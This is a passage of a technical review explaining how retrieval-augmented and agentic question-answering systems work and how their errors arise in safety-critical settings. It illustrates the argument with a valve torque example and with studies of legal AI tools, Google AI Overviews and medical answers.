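# Retrieval-Augmented and Agentic Question Answering in Safety-Critical Work: How Errors Arise, Spread and Are Detected

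## How systems that search before answering work

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of question answering in which a search adds passages to a language model's prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write, and the model answers from those passages. Without retrieval, a language model answers from its parameters, the numerical weights set during training. Those weights reflect text that the developers collected up to a certain date, which may not include a plant's maintenance manual or may include a version that is now outdated. RAG supplies the relevant pages when the question is asked, without changing the weights.

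Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a pre-trained text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia because engineers can replace an index and anyone can read its pages, while knowledge stored in a model's weights is hard to revise or trace. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their system's answer exactly matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a much larger model that answered from its weights alone.

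The simplest version, called single-pass RAG, searches once and then answers. In agentic retrieval, the model decides what to search for, reads the results, searches again and chooses when to stop.

In a hypothetical example, a technician asks such a system for the torque limit of a valve's bolts, which is the most turning force that may be applied to them. The document store holds two versions of the manual. Revision 3, which is out of date, gives the limit as 45 newton-metres (N·m), and the manufacturer's current Revision 4 gives it as 35 N·m. A technician who tightens the bolts to the old limit exceeds the current one by 29%.

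### Finding the passages

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues used 100-word blocks with no overlap, which turned the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages. Where the cut falls matters more in a manual than in an encyclopedia, because a torque table can land in one passage and the line naming its revision in another. Developers therefore often let neighbouring passages overlap and put a short header on each one. For example, the system in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation for a scientific facility* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) repeats 200 characters between neighbours and labels every passage with its file identifier, title and date.

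Next, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers also known as an embedding. In the design of Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, the list has 768 entries. A second encoder does the same for the question, and the similarity of the two is their dot product:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

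Here $E_Q(q)$ is the question's vector and $E_P(p)$ is the passage's. Each training example has a question, one passage that answers it and many that do not, and training adjusts the encoders until the right passage has the highest dot product with the question. Some of the wrong passages are deliberately hard ones, which share words with the question but lack the answer. Because a passage's vector does not depend on the question, the system can compute all 21 million passage vectors in advance. When a question arrives, the system only has to encode it and look up its nearest neighbours.

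The older method is keyword search. Its standard scoring rule, BM25, scores a passage by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for the passage's length. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage that answers it uses the word "villain", so the important words do not match, but the vectors for the question and passage can still lie close together. On Natural Questions, at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions with vector search and 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, at 68.8% to 63.2%. The people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words. A technician who types a part number is also using a term that appears in the passage, and Sainju and colleagues keep BM25 in their system because vector encoders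 often miss exact identifiers.

Many systems run both searches, and then have two ranked lists to merge. They cannot simply add the scores, because a BM25 score and a dot product are on different scales. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, got round this by ignoring the scores and using only the positions:

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d) = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{k + r(d)}, \qquad k = 60$$

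where $r(d)$ is the position of document $d$ in list $r$. Suppose the technician's question brings up three passages, and the two searches order them as follows.

| Passage | Keyword rank | Vector rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 3, torque table | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.03252 |
| Revision 4, torque table | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.03227 |
| General page on torque wrenches | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.03200 |

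Revision 3 ranks first by 0.00025. The sum uses only positions, so a document's date affects the result only if one of the two searches already used it for ranking.

The constant $k$ reduces the influence of a single high ranking. Suppose one passage ranks first in one list and tenth in the other, while a second passage ranks third in both. With $k = 0$, the first passage scores higher, at 1.1 to 0.67. With $k = 60$, the second scores slightly higher, at 0.0317 to 0.0307. The choice of 60 is largely a convention. When Cormack and colleagues varied $k$ from 0 to 500 in a pilot run, mean average precision, a common measure of ranking quality, stayed between 0.207 and 0.215.

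A reranker usually filters the merged list last. It is a cross-encoder, a model that takes in the question and one passage together and returns a relevance score. This allows a finer comparison than two vectors made separately, for example whether the passage concerns this valve or its neighbour in the same table. But the scores can't be computed in advance, and the model has to run once for every pair of question and passage. Developers therefore apply it only to a shortlist, which has 50 entries in the system of Sainju and colleagues. The handful of passages that remain after reranking go into the prompt.

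### Writing the answer

The prompt is ordinary text with slots for the passages and the question. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives two templates that differ only in their instructions. The plain template's instruction is to answer the question using the context below. The guarded template's instruction is to use only that context and to reply "I don't know" if the answer is not there. The guarded system relies on this instruction alone, with no separate mechanism to enforce abstention, which means declining to answer or reporting that the evidence does not settle the question.

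The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lewis and colleagues gave the process an exact form. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and retrieved passages $z$,

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

(This $k$ is the number of passages kept and is unrelated to the 60 above.) The first factor, $p(z \mid x)$, is the weight the retriever gives a passage. The product is the probability that the generator writes this answer given that passage. The sum runs over the retrieved passages, so an answer scores well if heavily weighted passages make it likely.

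Suppose that, in the valve example, the retriever gives revision 3 a weight of 0.6 and revision 4 a weight of 0.4. Given revision 3, the generator writes "45" with probability 0.9 and "35" with probability 0.05. Given revision 4, these probabilities are swapped. The total probability of "45" is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56, and that of "35" is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39. The generator has read both passages correctly, and "45" is more likely only because the retriever gave revision 3 more weight. Lewis and colleagues also tried a variant that computes the sum separately for each token, so that one sentence can draw on several passages.

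Most current systems no longer compute this sum. They put all the passages into one prompt and let the model read them together, so that each token depends on the question and on the whole set:

$$p(y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_k, y_{1:i-1})$$

Unless the prompt includes the retriever's scores, the model receives only two pieces of information from the ranking: which passages were selected and their order. Any weighing of revision 3 against revision 4 now happens inside the model.

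In both versions, the model still draws on information stored in its parameters. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. When the generator wrote the titles of two Hemingway novels, the passage that mentioned each novel mattered for the first token of its title. The weights on the passages then evened out, apparently because the generator could complete the title from its parameters. A sentence in a RAG answer can therefore combine retrieved information with information from the model's parameters, and its wording doesn't show which is which.

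The model generates citations token by token, like the rest of its text, and in most systems it generates quotations this way too. Each retrieved passage carries an identifier, the model is instructed to put that identifier after the claims the passage supports, and software turns it into a link to the source record. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for aircraft maintenance that handles quotations differently. When the model writes an opening bracket, the software sets the probability of every token to zero except the closing bracket and tokens that continue a word-for-word stretch of a retrieved passage. Text inside the brackets is therefore an exact copy, while the model composes the text around it freely.

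### When the model runs the search

A single-pass system has to answer from whatever its first query finds. It cannot search again if the technician's question was vague, or if the answer depends on a second document that can be identified only from the first. Agentic retrieval makes search an action that the model can take any number of times.

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of the many competing designs, describe the agent as a loop around a working memory. At step $t$ the memory $M_t$ holds the question and everything gathered so far. The model, acting on its instructions and on that memory, picks one of four kinds of action: retrieve, reason, use some other tool, or stop. If it retrieves, the text that comes back, $o_t$, goes into memory. If it reasons, its intermediate conclusion $c_t$ goes in:

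$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{o_t\} \quad \text{or} \quad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{c_t\}$$

When the system stops searching, it writes the final answer from its memory, $M_t$. This memory stores a sentence from the manual together with the model's own note about that sentence, and later steps draw on both.

For the valve, an agent might plan two sub-questions: which manual covers the part, and what torque limit that manual sets. It searches for the part number, opens the torque table in revision 3 and notes "limit 45 N·m". It could then answer, or it could notice the revision number in the header, search for a later revision, find the table in revision 4 and replace its note. The same loop allows both courses, and the difference is a single decision about whether to keep searching. The agent's trajectory is the complete record of such a run, including its plans, searches, readings, notes and final answer.

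Something has to end the loop. The model may choose to stop, but developers rarely leave it at that, because each further search costs time and money. Mishra and colleagues write the designer's problem as one of maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y, y^*) - \lambda \sum_{t} C(a_t)\Big]$$

where $R$ measures how close the answer $y$ comes to an ideal answer $y^*$, $C(a_t)$ is the cost of step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts. No deployed system can evaluate this directly, since nobody has the ideal answer at hand when the question comes in. In practice developers set a cap. The working prompt in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) allows six rounds of research unless the user asks for another number, and requires at least one tool call in each. The Argonne system of Sainju and colleagues scores its own draft and searches again if the score is too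 low, at most twice.

"Deep research" agents extend the loop to open-ended questions and long reports. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among the products that search many sources and write such reports. In *Deep Research*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide the work into four stages. The agent first breaks the question into an ordered list of sub-goals. It then writes several search queries for each sub-goal, based on the plan and the evidence found so far. Next, it explores the web with those queries, following links and discarding what looks redundant. Finally, it selects and arranges the evidence and writes the report.

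Compared with a plain agentic search, deep research adds an explicit plan at the start, a much larger body of notes in the middle and a document with many separate claims at the end. It also puts more steps between a source and the sentence that cites it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) contrasts short retrieve-and-answer settings, where the system typically uses the retrieved evidence directly, with deep research, where the agent writes from a state that mixes outside evidence with its own analyses and syntheses. For example, the agent that comes with *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research inside companies, saves what it has read and found in its own vector store, and the component that writes the report searches that store. The report therefore depends on two retrievals, one from the original sources and one from the agent's store.

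### What makes the work safety-critical

*Safety Critical Systems* (Knight, 2002) gives the usual engineering definition: a system is safety-critical if its failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. The paper adds that many information systems were coming to fit this definition, although they only inform people and don't move machinery. A question-answering system is such a system, and it does harm through an operator, such as a clinician, technician or control-room worker, who acts on its answers.

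For such a system, the definition must also include how little chance the operator has to check the answer before acting. A wrong answer about a rare drug interaction is grave, but a pharmacist with an afternoon and a reference book may well catch it. During a resuscitation, clinicians act on the same answer immediately. Even with enough time, the operator may lack access to the source or the training to judge it. The mistake may also leave no visible trace, as when a bolt is tightened to 45 N·m instead of 35 N·m.

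American regulation of medical software also considers whether clinicians can check a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support programs from the rules for medical devices, and FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), covers which ones qualify. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to the law firm Covington's reading in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency holds that software for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review, but has not defined when a decision counts as time-critical. A summary by CITI Program, a training provider, explains that clinicians in a hurry lack the time to look and that people over-rely on automated suggestions, especially in urgent settings.

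The form of the answer also matters. Signé and colleagues point out that aircraft mechanics must follow approved manuals strictly, so even paraphrasing a procedure may put the work out of compliance. A torque limit must be given exactly. Safety here concerns wrong answers to legitimate questions. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) was designed to measure something different, a model's refusal of harmful requests.

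### The argument for retrieval

The case for trusting a retrieval system in such work rests on five premises.

1. The documents hold the right, current answer. Revision 4 is in the store, and it says 35 N·m.
2. The search finds it. The torque table from revision 4 is among the few passages that reach the prompt.
3. The model uses it. It writes 35, and does not take 45 from a neighbouring passage or some other figure from its weights.
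4. Failing that, the model abstains. If the passages do not amount to what researchers call sufficient context, text with enough information for a definite answer, the technician reads that the manual extracts do not settle the limit.
5. The citation lets the operator check. The technician opens the cited page, sees the revision number and the figure, and notices if either is wrong.

The first three premises form a chain, and a correct answer from the documents requires all three. The other two are safeguards for when one of those fails. An agent has to satisfy the second and third premises many times in one trajectory, since each new search may find or miss the right table and each new note may copy it wrongly.

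The fifth premise is that the operator is part of the system. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026), a study of RAG for fault-finding in a large industrial system, describes how this can work. When the sources are displayed, the operator can use them to recover steps missing from a procedure and strike out extra ones.

Put as probabilities, the argument concerns how often an operator acts on a wrong answer:

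$$P(\text{harmful reliance}) = P(F)\; P(W \mid F)\; P(M \mid F, W)$$

$F$ is the event that at least one of the first three premises fails, $W$ that the model then gives a wrong answer when it should have abstained, and $M$ that the operator misses the error. Multiplying their rates is appealing because unremarkable rates can give a small product. In an invented example, if the chain breaks on one question in ten, the model gives a wrong answer to one in five of those, and the operator misses one in five of the wrong answers, the product is 0.4%. The second and third rates are conditional. They apply only to questions on which retrieval has already gone wrong, so a model's overall abstention rate or an operator's overall rate of catching mistakes cannot replace them.

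## What counts as a hallucination when sources are supplied

To measure those rates, researchers must first define a wrong answer, and their definitions differ. An answer written from retrieved passages can have some of three properties and lack others. It is correct if it is true or, for something like a torque limit, if it matches the authoritative document in force. It is faithful if the passages in the prompt support it, whether or not those passages are right. It has citation support if the source cited for a claim supports that claim.

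Suppose the valve's torque table in revision 4 has a footnote. The limit is 35 N·m for dry threads but 28 N·m for oiled threads, because oil reduces friction and the same torque then stretches the bolt further. A technician asks for the limit and gets one of these answers.

| Answer | Correct | Faithful | Citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "45 N·m", citing revision 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "35 N·m", no citation, when the search found only a general page on torque wrenches | Yes | No | No citation |
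| "35 N·m", citing the torque-wrench page, when revision 4 was also in the prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| "35 N·m", citing revision 4, without the footnote | Yes, for dry threads | Yes | Yes |

The answer of 45 N·m would pass any comparison with its source, because the source itself is wrong. The uncited 35 N·m came from the model's weights and is correct, but nothing in the wording distinguishes it from a wrong figure produced the same way. The miscited 35 N·m is also correct, but a technician who opens the link will not find the figure there and may discard it. The answer that omits the footnote has no fault on any of the three counts, yet a technician who follows it with oiled bolts will overtighten them by 25%.

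In much of computer science, a hallucination is a claim that the supplied sources do not support, which is a failure of faithfulness. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) instead count a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that does not back the claim. They call a correct statement with no citation "ungrounded" and classify it as incomplete. The definitions therefore disagree on the first three answers in the table. The outdated 45 N·m and the miscited 35 N·m are hallucinations only under Magesh and colleagues' definition, and the uncited 35 N·m is one only under the faithfulness definition. Neither definition counts the missing footnote as a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues code a partly complete answer as correct if nothing in it is false.

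Magesh and colleagues use the wider definition because a lawyer needs the governing law, and a tool that faithfully reports an overruled case has failed to provide it. The companies selling the tools had defined hallucination much more narrowly. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for cases or statutes that do not exist. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues found this true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When they asked its tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real opinion by another judge. They point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations by LexisNexis's standard.

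### Splitting an answer into claims

Most answers contain more than one statement, and some of the statements may be sound while others are not. Researchers therefore break an answer into atomic claims, each of which states a single fact and makes sense on its own. Take the sentence "The limit for these bolts is 35 N·m, which revision 4 lowered from 45, and it applies to dry threads." It splits into three:

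1. The torque limit for the valve's bolts is 35 N·m.
2. Revision 4 lowered the torque limit for the valve's bolts from 45 N·m.
3. The torque limit of 35 N·m for the valve's bolts applies to dry threads.

If the prompt contained only the torque table from revision 4, the first and third claims are supported but the second is not, because that table does not give the old figure. The second claim is still true, and a reader with both manuals could confirm it.

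*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) applied this method to the summaries that Google generates at the top of its search results. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split compound sentences, replaced pronouns with names, and removed headings and duplicate facts. It then compared each resulting claim with the text of the summary's cited pages and gave the claim one of five labels. "Clear" means a cited page explicitly supports the claim, while "vague" means the support is only general or inferred. "Ambiguous" means two cited pages conflict. "Incorrect" means a cited page contradicts the claim. For example, one summary described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but its source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. "Omitted" means no cited page mentions the claim.

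Two annotators checked how the model had split 100 summaries into claims. Of the 1,379 extracted claims, only 24 broke the rules, half of them because they depended on a name or fact given elsewhere. But the model had left out 273 facts, about one in six, so those never reached the checking stage. The annotators also reviewed 100 verdicts from the checking stage and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model's verdict was too lenient. Dedicated claim checkers automate the same comparison inside a working system.

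Splitting answers into claims also changes what a percentage means. Suppose 11% of claims lack support and a typical answer contains 13 claims. If the unsupported claims fell at random, only about 22% of answers ($0.89^{13}$) would be free of them. Xu and colleagues found full support in 41.9% of the summaries they checked, so the unsupported claims cluster in some summaries more than they would by chance. The same data can therefore yield a rate of 11% if one counts unsupported claims, or 58% if one counts answers with at least one unsupported claim. Counting answers penalises length, because every extra sentence could add an unsupported claim.

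A list of claims contains only what the answer states. The answer "35 N·m" omits the footnote about oil, so comparing its claims with the sources will not reveal the omission.

### Commercial legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three retrieval products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. A Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that RAG cut hallucinations in the Westlaw product "to nearly zero". For comparison, the researchers ran GPT-4 without retrieval.

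The test used 202 questions, of which 162 were written or adapted for it and 40 were taken word for word from existing sets. The researchers registered all of them publicly beforehand, so that nobody could choose questions based on how the tools performed. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation. Seventy were about law that varies by place or time, such as overturned cases and points on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal training graded every response by hand. On a sample of 48 responses, a grader who had not seen the first grades gave the same overall verdict 85.4% of the time.

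| Tool | Accurate (correct and properly cited) | Incomplete (refused or uncited) | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval helped. The equal rates for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI are misleading because Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, often gave no usable answer. With incomplete responses excluded, hallucinations make up about a fifth of the remaining responses for Lexis+ AI and over 40% for both Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's rate also reflects the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, because a single false statement was enough to mark a response as hallucinated.

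Few of these errors involved invented cases. Westlaw's answer on the Supreme Court decision *Robers v. United States* stated the opposite of what the court held. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that overruled it as support. This resembles the revision 3 example, except that here the system had the newer document. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not the exact text in the prompt, so they inferred likely causes from the documents, often more than one per error. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Errors of reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, which usually went wrong by misreading documents that looked relevant.

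Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not offer their rates as an estimate for everyday use. The rates also describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis had released a new assistant, Protégé, by the time the journal version appeared in 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August of that year. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study covers neither product.

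A later test, *VLAIR* (2025) by the benchmarking company Vals AI, gives a better picture of what such tools can do, though it does not repeat the earlier one. Vals AI put 200 questions from American law firms to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers working without generative AI. It collected the answers in July 2025, and lawyers and law librarians graded them without knowing who or what had written them. When the specialist products gave an answer, their accuracy was 78% to 81%, and ChatGPT's was 80%. On a weighted score that also covered sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The specialist products' main advantage over ChatGPT was the quality of their sources, on which they scored 6 points higher on average.

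These figures do not show that the error rates in the Stanford-led study have halved, because Vals AI awarded partial credit and reported no hallucination rate. Each question also came with a note listing the jurisdictions to search, which removed one of the harder parts of the job. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were all missing, so neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw has a score. When ChatGPT could not find a judgment or statute, it often reported this and then answered from its training data, and the graders sometimes gave it points. Under a faithfulness standard, those answers would be hallucinations even with the caveat, though they may be useful leads for a lawyer who reads it.

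### Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues studied AI Overviews, the search summaries that a version of Google's Gemini model writes from retrieved web pages, with links attached. They are probably the most widely read RAG answers in the world. For The New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested them with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short, difficult factual questions. According to The Decoder, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The overviews answered correctly 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second.

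Support for the answers seems to have fallen as accuracy rose, but the press misreported the numbers. The Decoder reported that readers could not verify 56% of correct answers through the links, up from 37%. Oumi's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), gives those figures as shares of all answers, right or wrong, to the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews and citations in both rounds. Of these answers, 89% were correct in the first round and 94% in the second. Among correct answers alone, the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%.

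For Gemini 3 alone, Oumi had a much larger sample of 1,609 questions. The overviews answered 1,472 correctly, but 842 of those correct answers (57%) contained at least one claim that the cited text did not support. This agrees with the Times sentence reproduced in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, which put the share at more than half. Only 39% of all 1,609 overviews were both correct and fully supported. The 19-point increase between rounds comes from the smaller sample of 158 questions. It is unlikely to be chance, but that sample includes only questions that happened to have traceable citations in both rounds.

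Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson objected that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for and that some of its reference answers are wrong. Google preferred a version it had fact-checked, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about 3 percentage points of each other. This answers the objection about wrong reference answers fairly well, but not the one about unrepresentative questions, because the checked set comes from the same pool of obscure facts.

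The grading also has weaknesses. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was correct, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the sources supported each claim. Oumi sells tools for building such models. Its staff checked the judges by hand on a small sample. On 25 accurate overviews, they found that HallOumi++ had made no false positive judgments and about 3% false negatives, but 25 overviews are too few to rule out a moderate error rate. A more important weakness is that Oumi compared the claims with the highlighted fragments that Google's links often point to, not with the full pages. Webb concedes that Gemini may have used other parts of the page, or sources that the overview never listed. "Unsupported" here means that the highlighted text does not back the claim. This fairly describes what a reader who follows the link would first see, but it is a poor guide to whether Gemini made something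 up.

Xu and colleagues used the full pages and got a lower figure. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches, of which 13.7% produced an overview, and extracted 98,020 checkable claims. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support, compared with a third in Oumi's data. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. The searches also differed, as people write a great deal about trending topics, while SimpleQA asks for facts that are hard to find.

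Even 11% may be too high for these searches. The crawler could not read pages on YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the crawler reached them. Health questions had the highest support rate, at 94.8% of claims, but that category included only 74 overviews. Xu and colleagues compared claims with the cited pages, not with the facts, so an overview that accurately repeats a mistaken page counts as fully supported. Oumi also measured correctness, but only for the fact the question asked about. It checked any additional facts in the overview only for support.

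### What a reader can check from a citation

The fifth premise of the case for retrieval was that citations let the operator catch the system's errors, but how well this works depends on the error. A technician who follows the link from "45 N·m" finds 45 in the manual, and will spot the problem only by looking at the revision number and knowing, or finding out, that a later revision exists. The 35 N·m figure has no citation to check. A technician who opens the link to the torque-wrench page will see at once that the citation is wrong. The footnote about oil is at the bottom of the table, and a technician who opened the page to confirm a number may not read that far.

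The legal study has real examples at both ends. Asked when the "undue burden" standard applies to abortion laws, Ask Practical Law AI described it as current, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. One of the articles it cited had the words "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title, so a lawyer could have caught the error without opening the link. Magesh and colleagues several times saw Westlaw make a statement that rested on an overruled case without citing that case. They suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw's database flags as no longer good law. The omission is presumably meant to keep lawyers from relying on bad cases, but it removes the citations that would expose the claims most likely to be false.

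Checking also takes time. A lawyer must open each source, read enough to understand it, work out whether it still has authority, and compare it with the claim. Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers must either do this for every proposition, losing much of the time the tool was supposed to save, or neglect their professional duty to supervise the work. AI Overviews have a median of 12 claims and 8 links, and few people will go through them all. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. The participants were members of the public looking things up, and a mechanic who must sign for a repair has more reason to open the manual. Still, the premise depends on the operator reading the source, and a fluent answer above the links makes that seem less necessary.

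### Accurate answers that mislead

An answer can also pass every check on its claims and leave the reader with a false belief. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that this is common in medicine in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. A patient who asks a doctor about the symptoms of a disease expects to be told if many physicians doubt that the disease exists. If the doctor lists only the symptoms, the patient will reasonably assume that the disease is established. Wong and colleagues contend that RAG systems answer the literal question, pick out sentences that fit it and drop the context needed to understand them. Each sentence can then match its source while the answer as a whole gives a false impression that reading the full source would have corrected.

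One study put 178 queries to Google's AI Overviews and to Perplexity, a search engine that writes cited answers. The first set of queries concerned 13 disputed diagnoses. When the query was just the name of the condition, every response from both systems mentioned the dispute. When the query asked for the condition's symptoms, and so took the condition for granted, 56% of Google's responses and 69% of Perplexity's mentioned the dispute.

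The researchers also asked why each of 28 medical procedures is safe, and then why it is dangerous. The two phrasings brought up largely different sources. The researchers measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number on either list, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. It averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. Queries about complications mostly produced bare lists. Among Google's responses to these queries, 4% gave any figure for how rare the complications are and 6% mentioned benefits. For Perplexity, the shares were 5% and 10%.

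Two answers show how context gets lost. One, to a query about whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer, noted that many patients choose the operation to avoid the cancer returning. The source made clear that the operation is no better at preventing this than less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. The other answer described a rise in a diabetes statistic from 10.3% to 11.6% as a "significant increase". In the source, "significant" meant statistically significant, but a lay reader will take it to mean "large".

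This evidence shows what the responses left out, which is less than the paper's title claims. The queries came from templates, several of them deliberately leading, and GPT-4o did the labelling, with spot checks by the researchers. The researchers did not ask patients what they believed after reading the responses or what they then did. An audit cited in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gives some support to the finding about omissions. It found that the vast majority of overviews on pregnancy and baby care lacked basic medical safeguards. The high score for health claims in the study by Xu and colleagues does not contradict the finding about omissions, because a list of genuine complications without their rates would score just as well.

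Wong and colleagues raise the best objection to their own position, which is that perhaps a system should return only what the user asked for. On this view, a patient searching for complications may already know the benefits, unrequested warnings clutter the answer, and a system that guesses at hidden motives takes control away from the user. Anyone who wants more can follow the links. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, that good health literacy does not fully prevent this, and that experts can use separate tools built for them.

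That answer is reasonable for the public but weaker for people in safety-critical work, who are experts. A control-room operator who asks for a pressure limit does not want a paragraph on why pressure matters. But this objection applies to background the user could do without, such as the benefits of a hysterectomy when the question is about its complications. Leaving out information that changes the answer is different. A torque limit depends on whether the threads are oiled, so a technician who asks only for the number still needs to know that.

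To detect that kind of omission, someone must first list what a complete answer has to contain. The law firms in Vals AI's test did this by supplying reference answers, and the lawyers tested lost marks partly because their short replies left out elements the firms had listed. For the valve, the list would have to include the footnote, so whoever writes it would need to know that the footnote matters.

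## How retrieval errors reach the answer in a single pass

The footnote about oiled threads can be lost at four points between the manual and the answer. Software can separate it from its table, the search can miss it, the reranker can place it too low, or the model can receive it and leave it out of the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) groups 16 types of error by these four stages. The researchers, at Layer 6 AI in Toronto, built a typical single-pass system and ran it on 3,108 English questions from fields such as finance, law and medicine. A language model marked 832 of the answers as wrong, and an automatic classifier assigned each of these to a stage.

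| Stage | What goes wrong | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking (cutting documents into passages) | Passages are too small, too large or separated from their context | 239 (29%) |
| Retrieval | The search misses relevant passages or returns loosely related ones | 262 (31%) |
| Reranking | A relevant passage falls below the cut-off, or an irrelevant one rises above it | 59 (7%) |
| Generation | The model misreads, omits or invents something, or answers when it should abstain | 272 (33%) |

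These shares are rough. Leung and colleagues also classified 377 wrong answers by hand, and the classifier's choice of stage matched the human one for only 57.8% of them. The human annotators attributed 43% of these errors to retrieval and 25% to generation, while the classifier attributed nearly equal shares to the two. The table therefore probably understates how often retrieval was at fault.

### The main faults

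Most of the chunking errors, 207 of 239, were what Leung and colleagues call context mismatch, where a cut separates a statement from the words that explain it. In the valve manual, one passage might end with "35 N·m" and the next begin with "28 N·m if oiled". The second passage names neither the valve nor the word "torque", so it scores poorly against the technician's question. The first passage still looks complete and gives the model no sign of an exception. Leung and colleagues saw this with a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search missed it and returned a neighbouring passage that named the Philippines but gave a vaguer reason.

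Larger passages keep the exception with its limit, but they mix topics, and a single vector then has to represent all of them. Loghmani (2026), in *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval*, measures the resulting overlap. His index is the share of pairs of text segments on different topics whose vectors are more similar than a threshold $\alpha$:

$$EI = \frac{\text{different-topic pairs with similarity above } \alpha}{\text{all different-topic pairs}}$$

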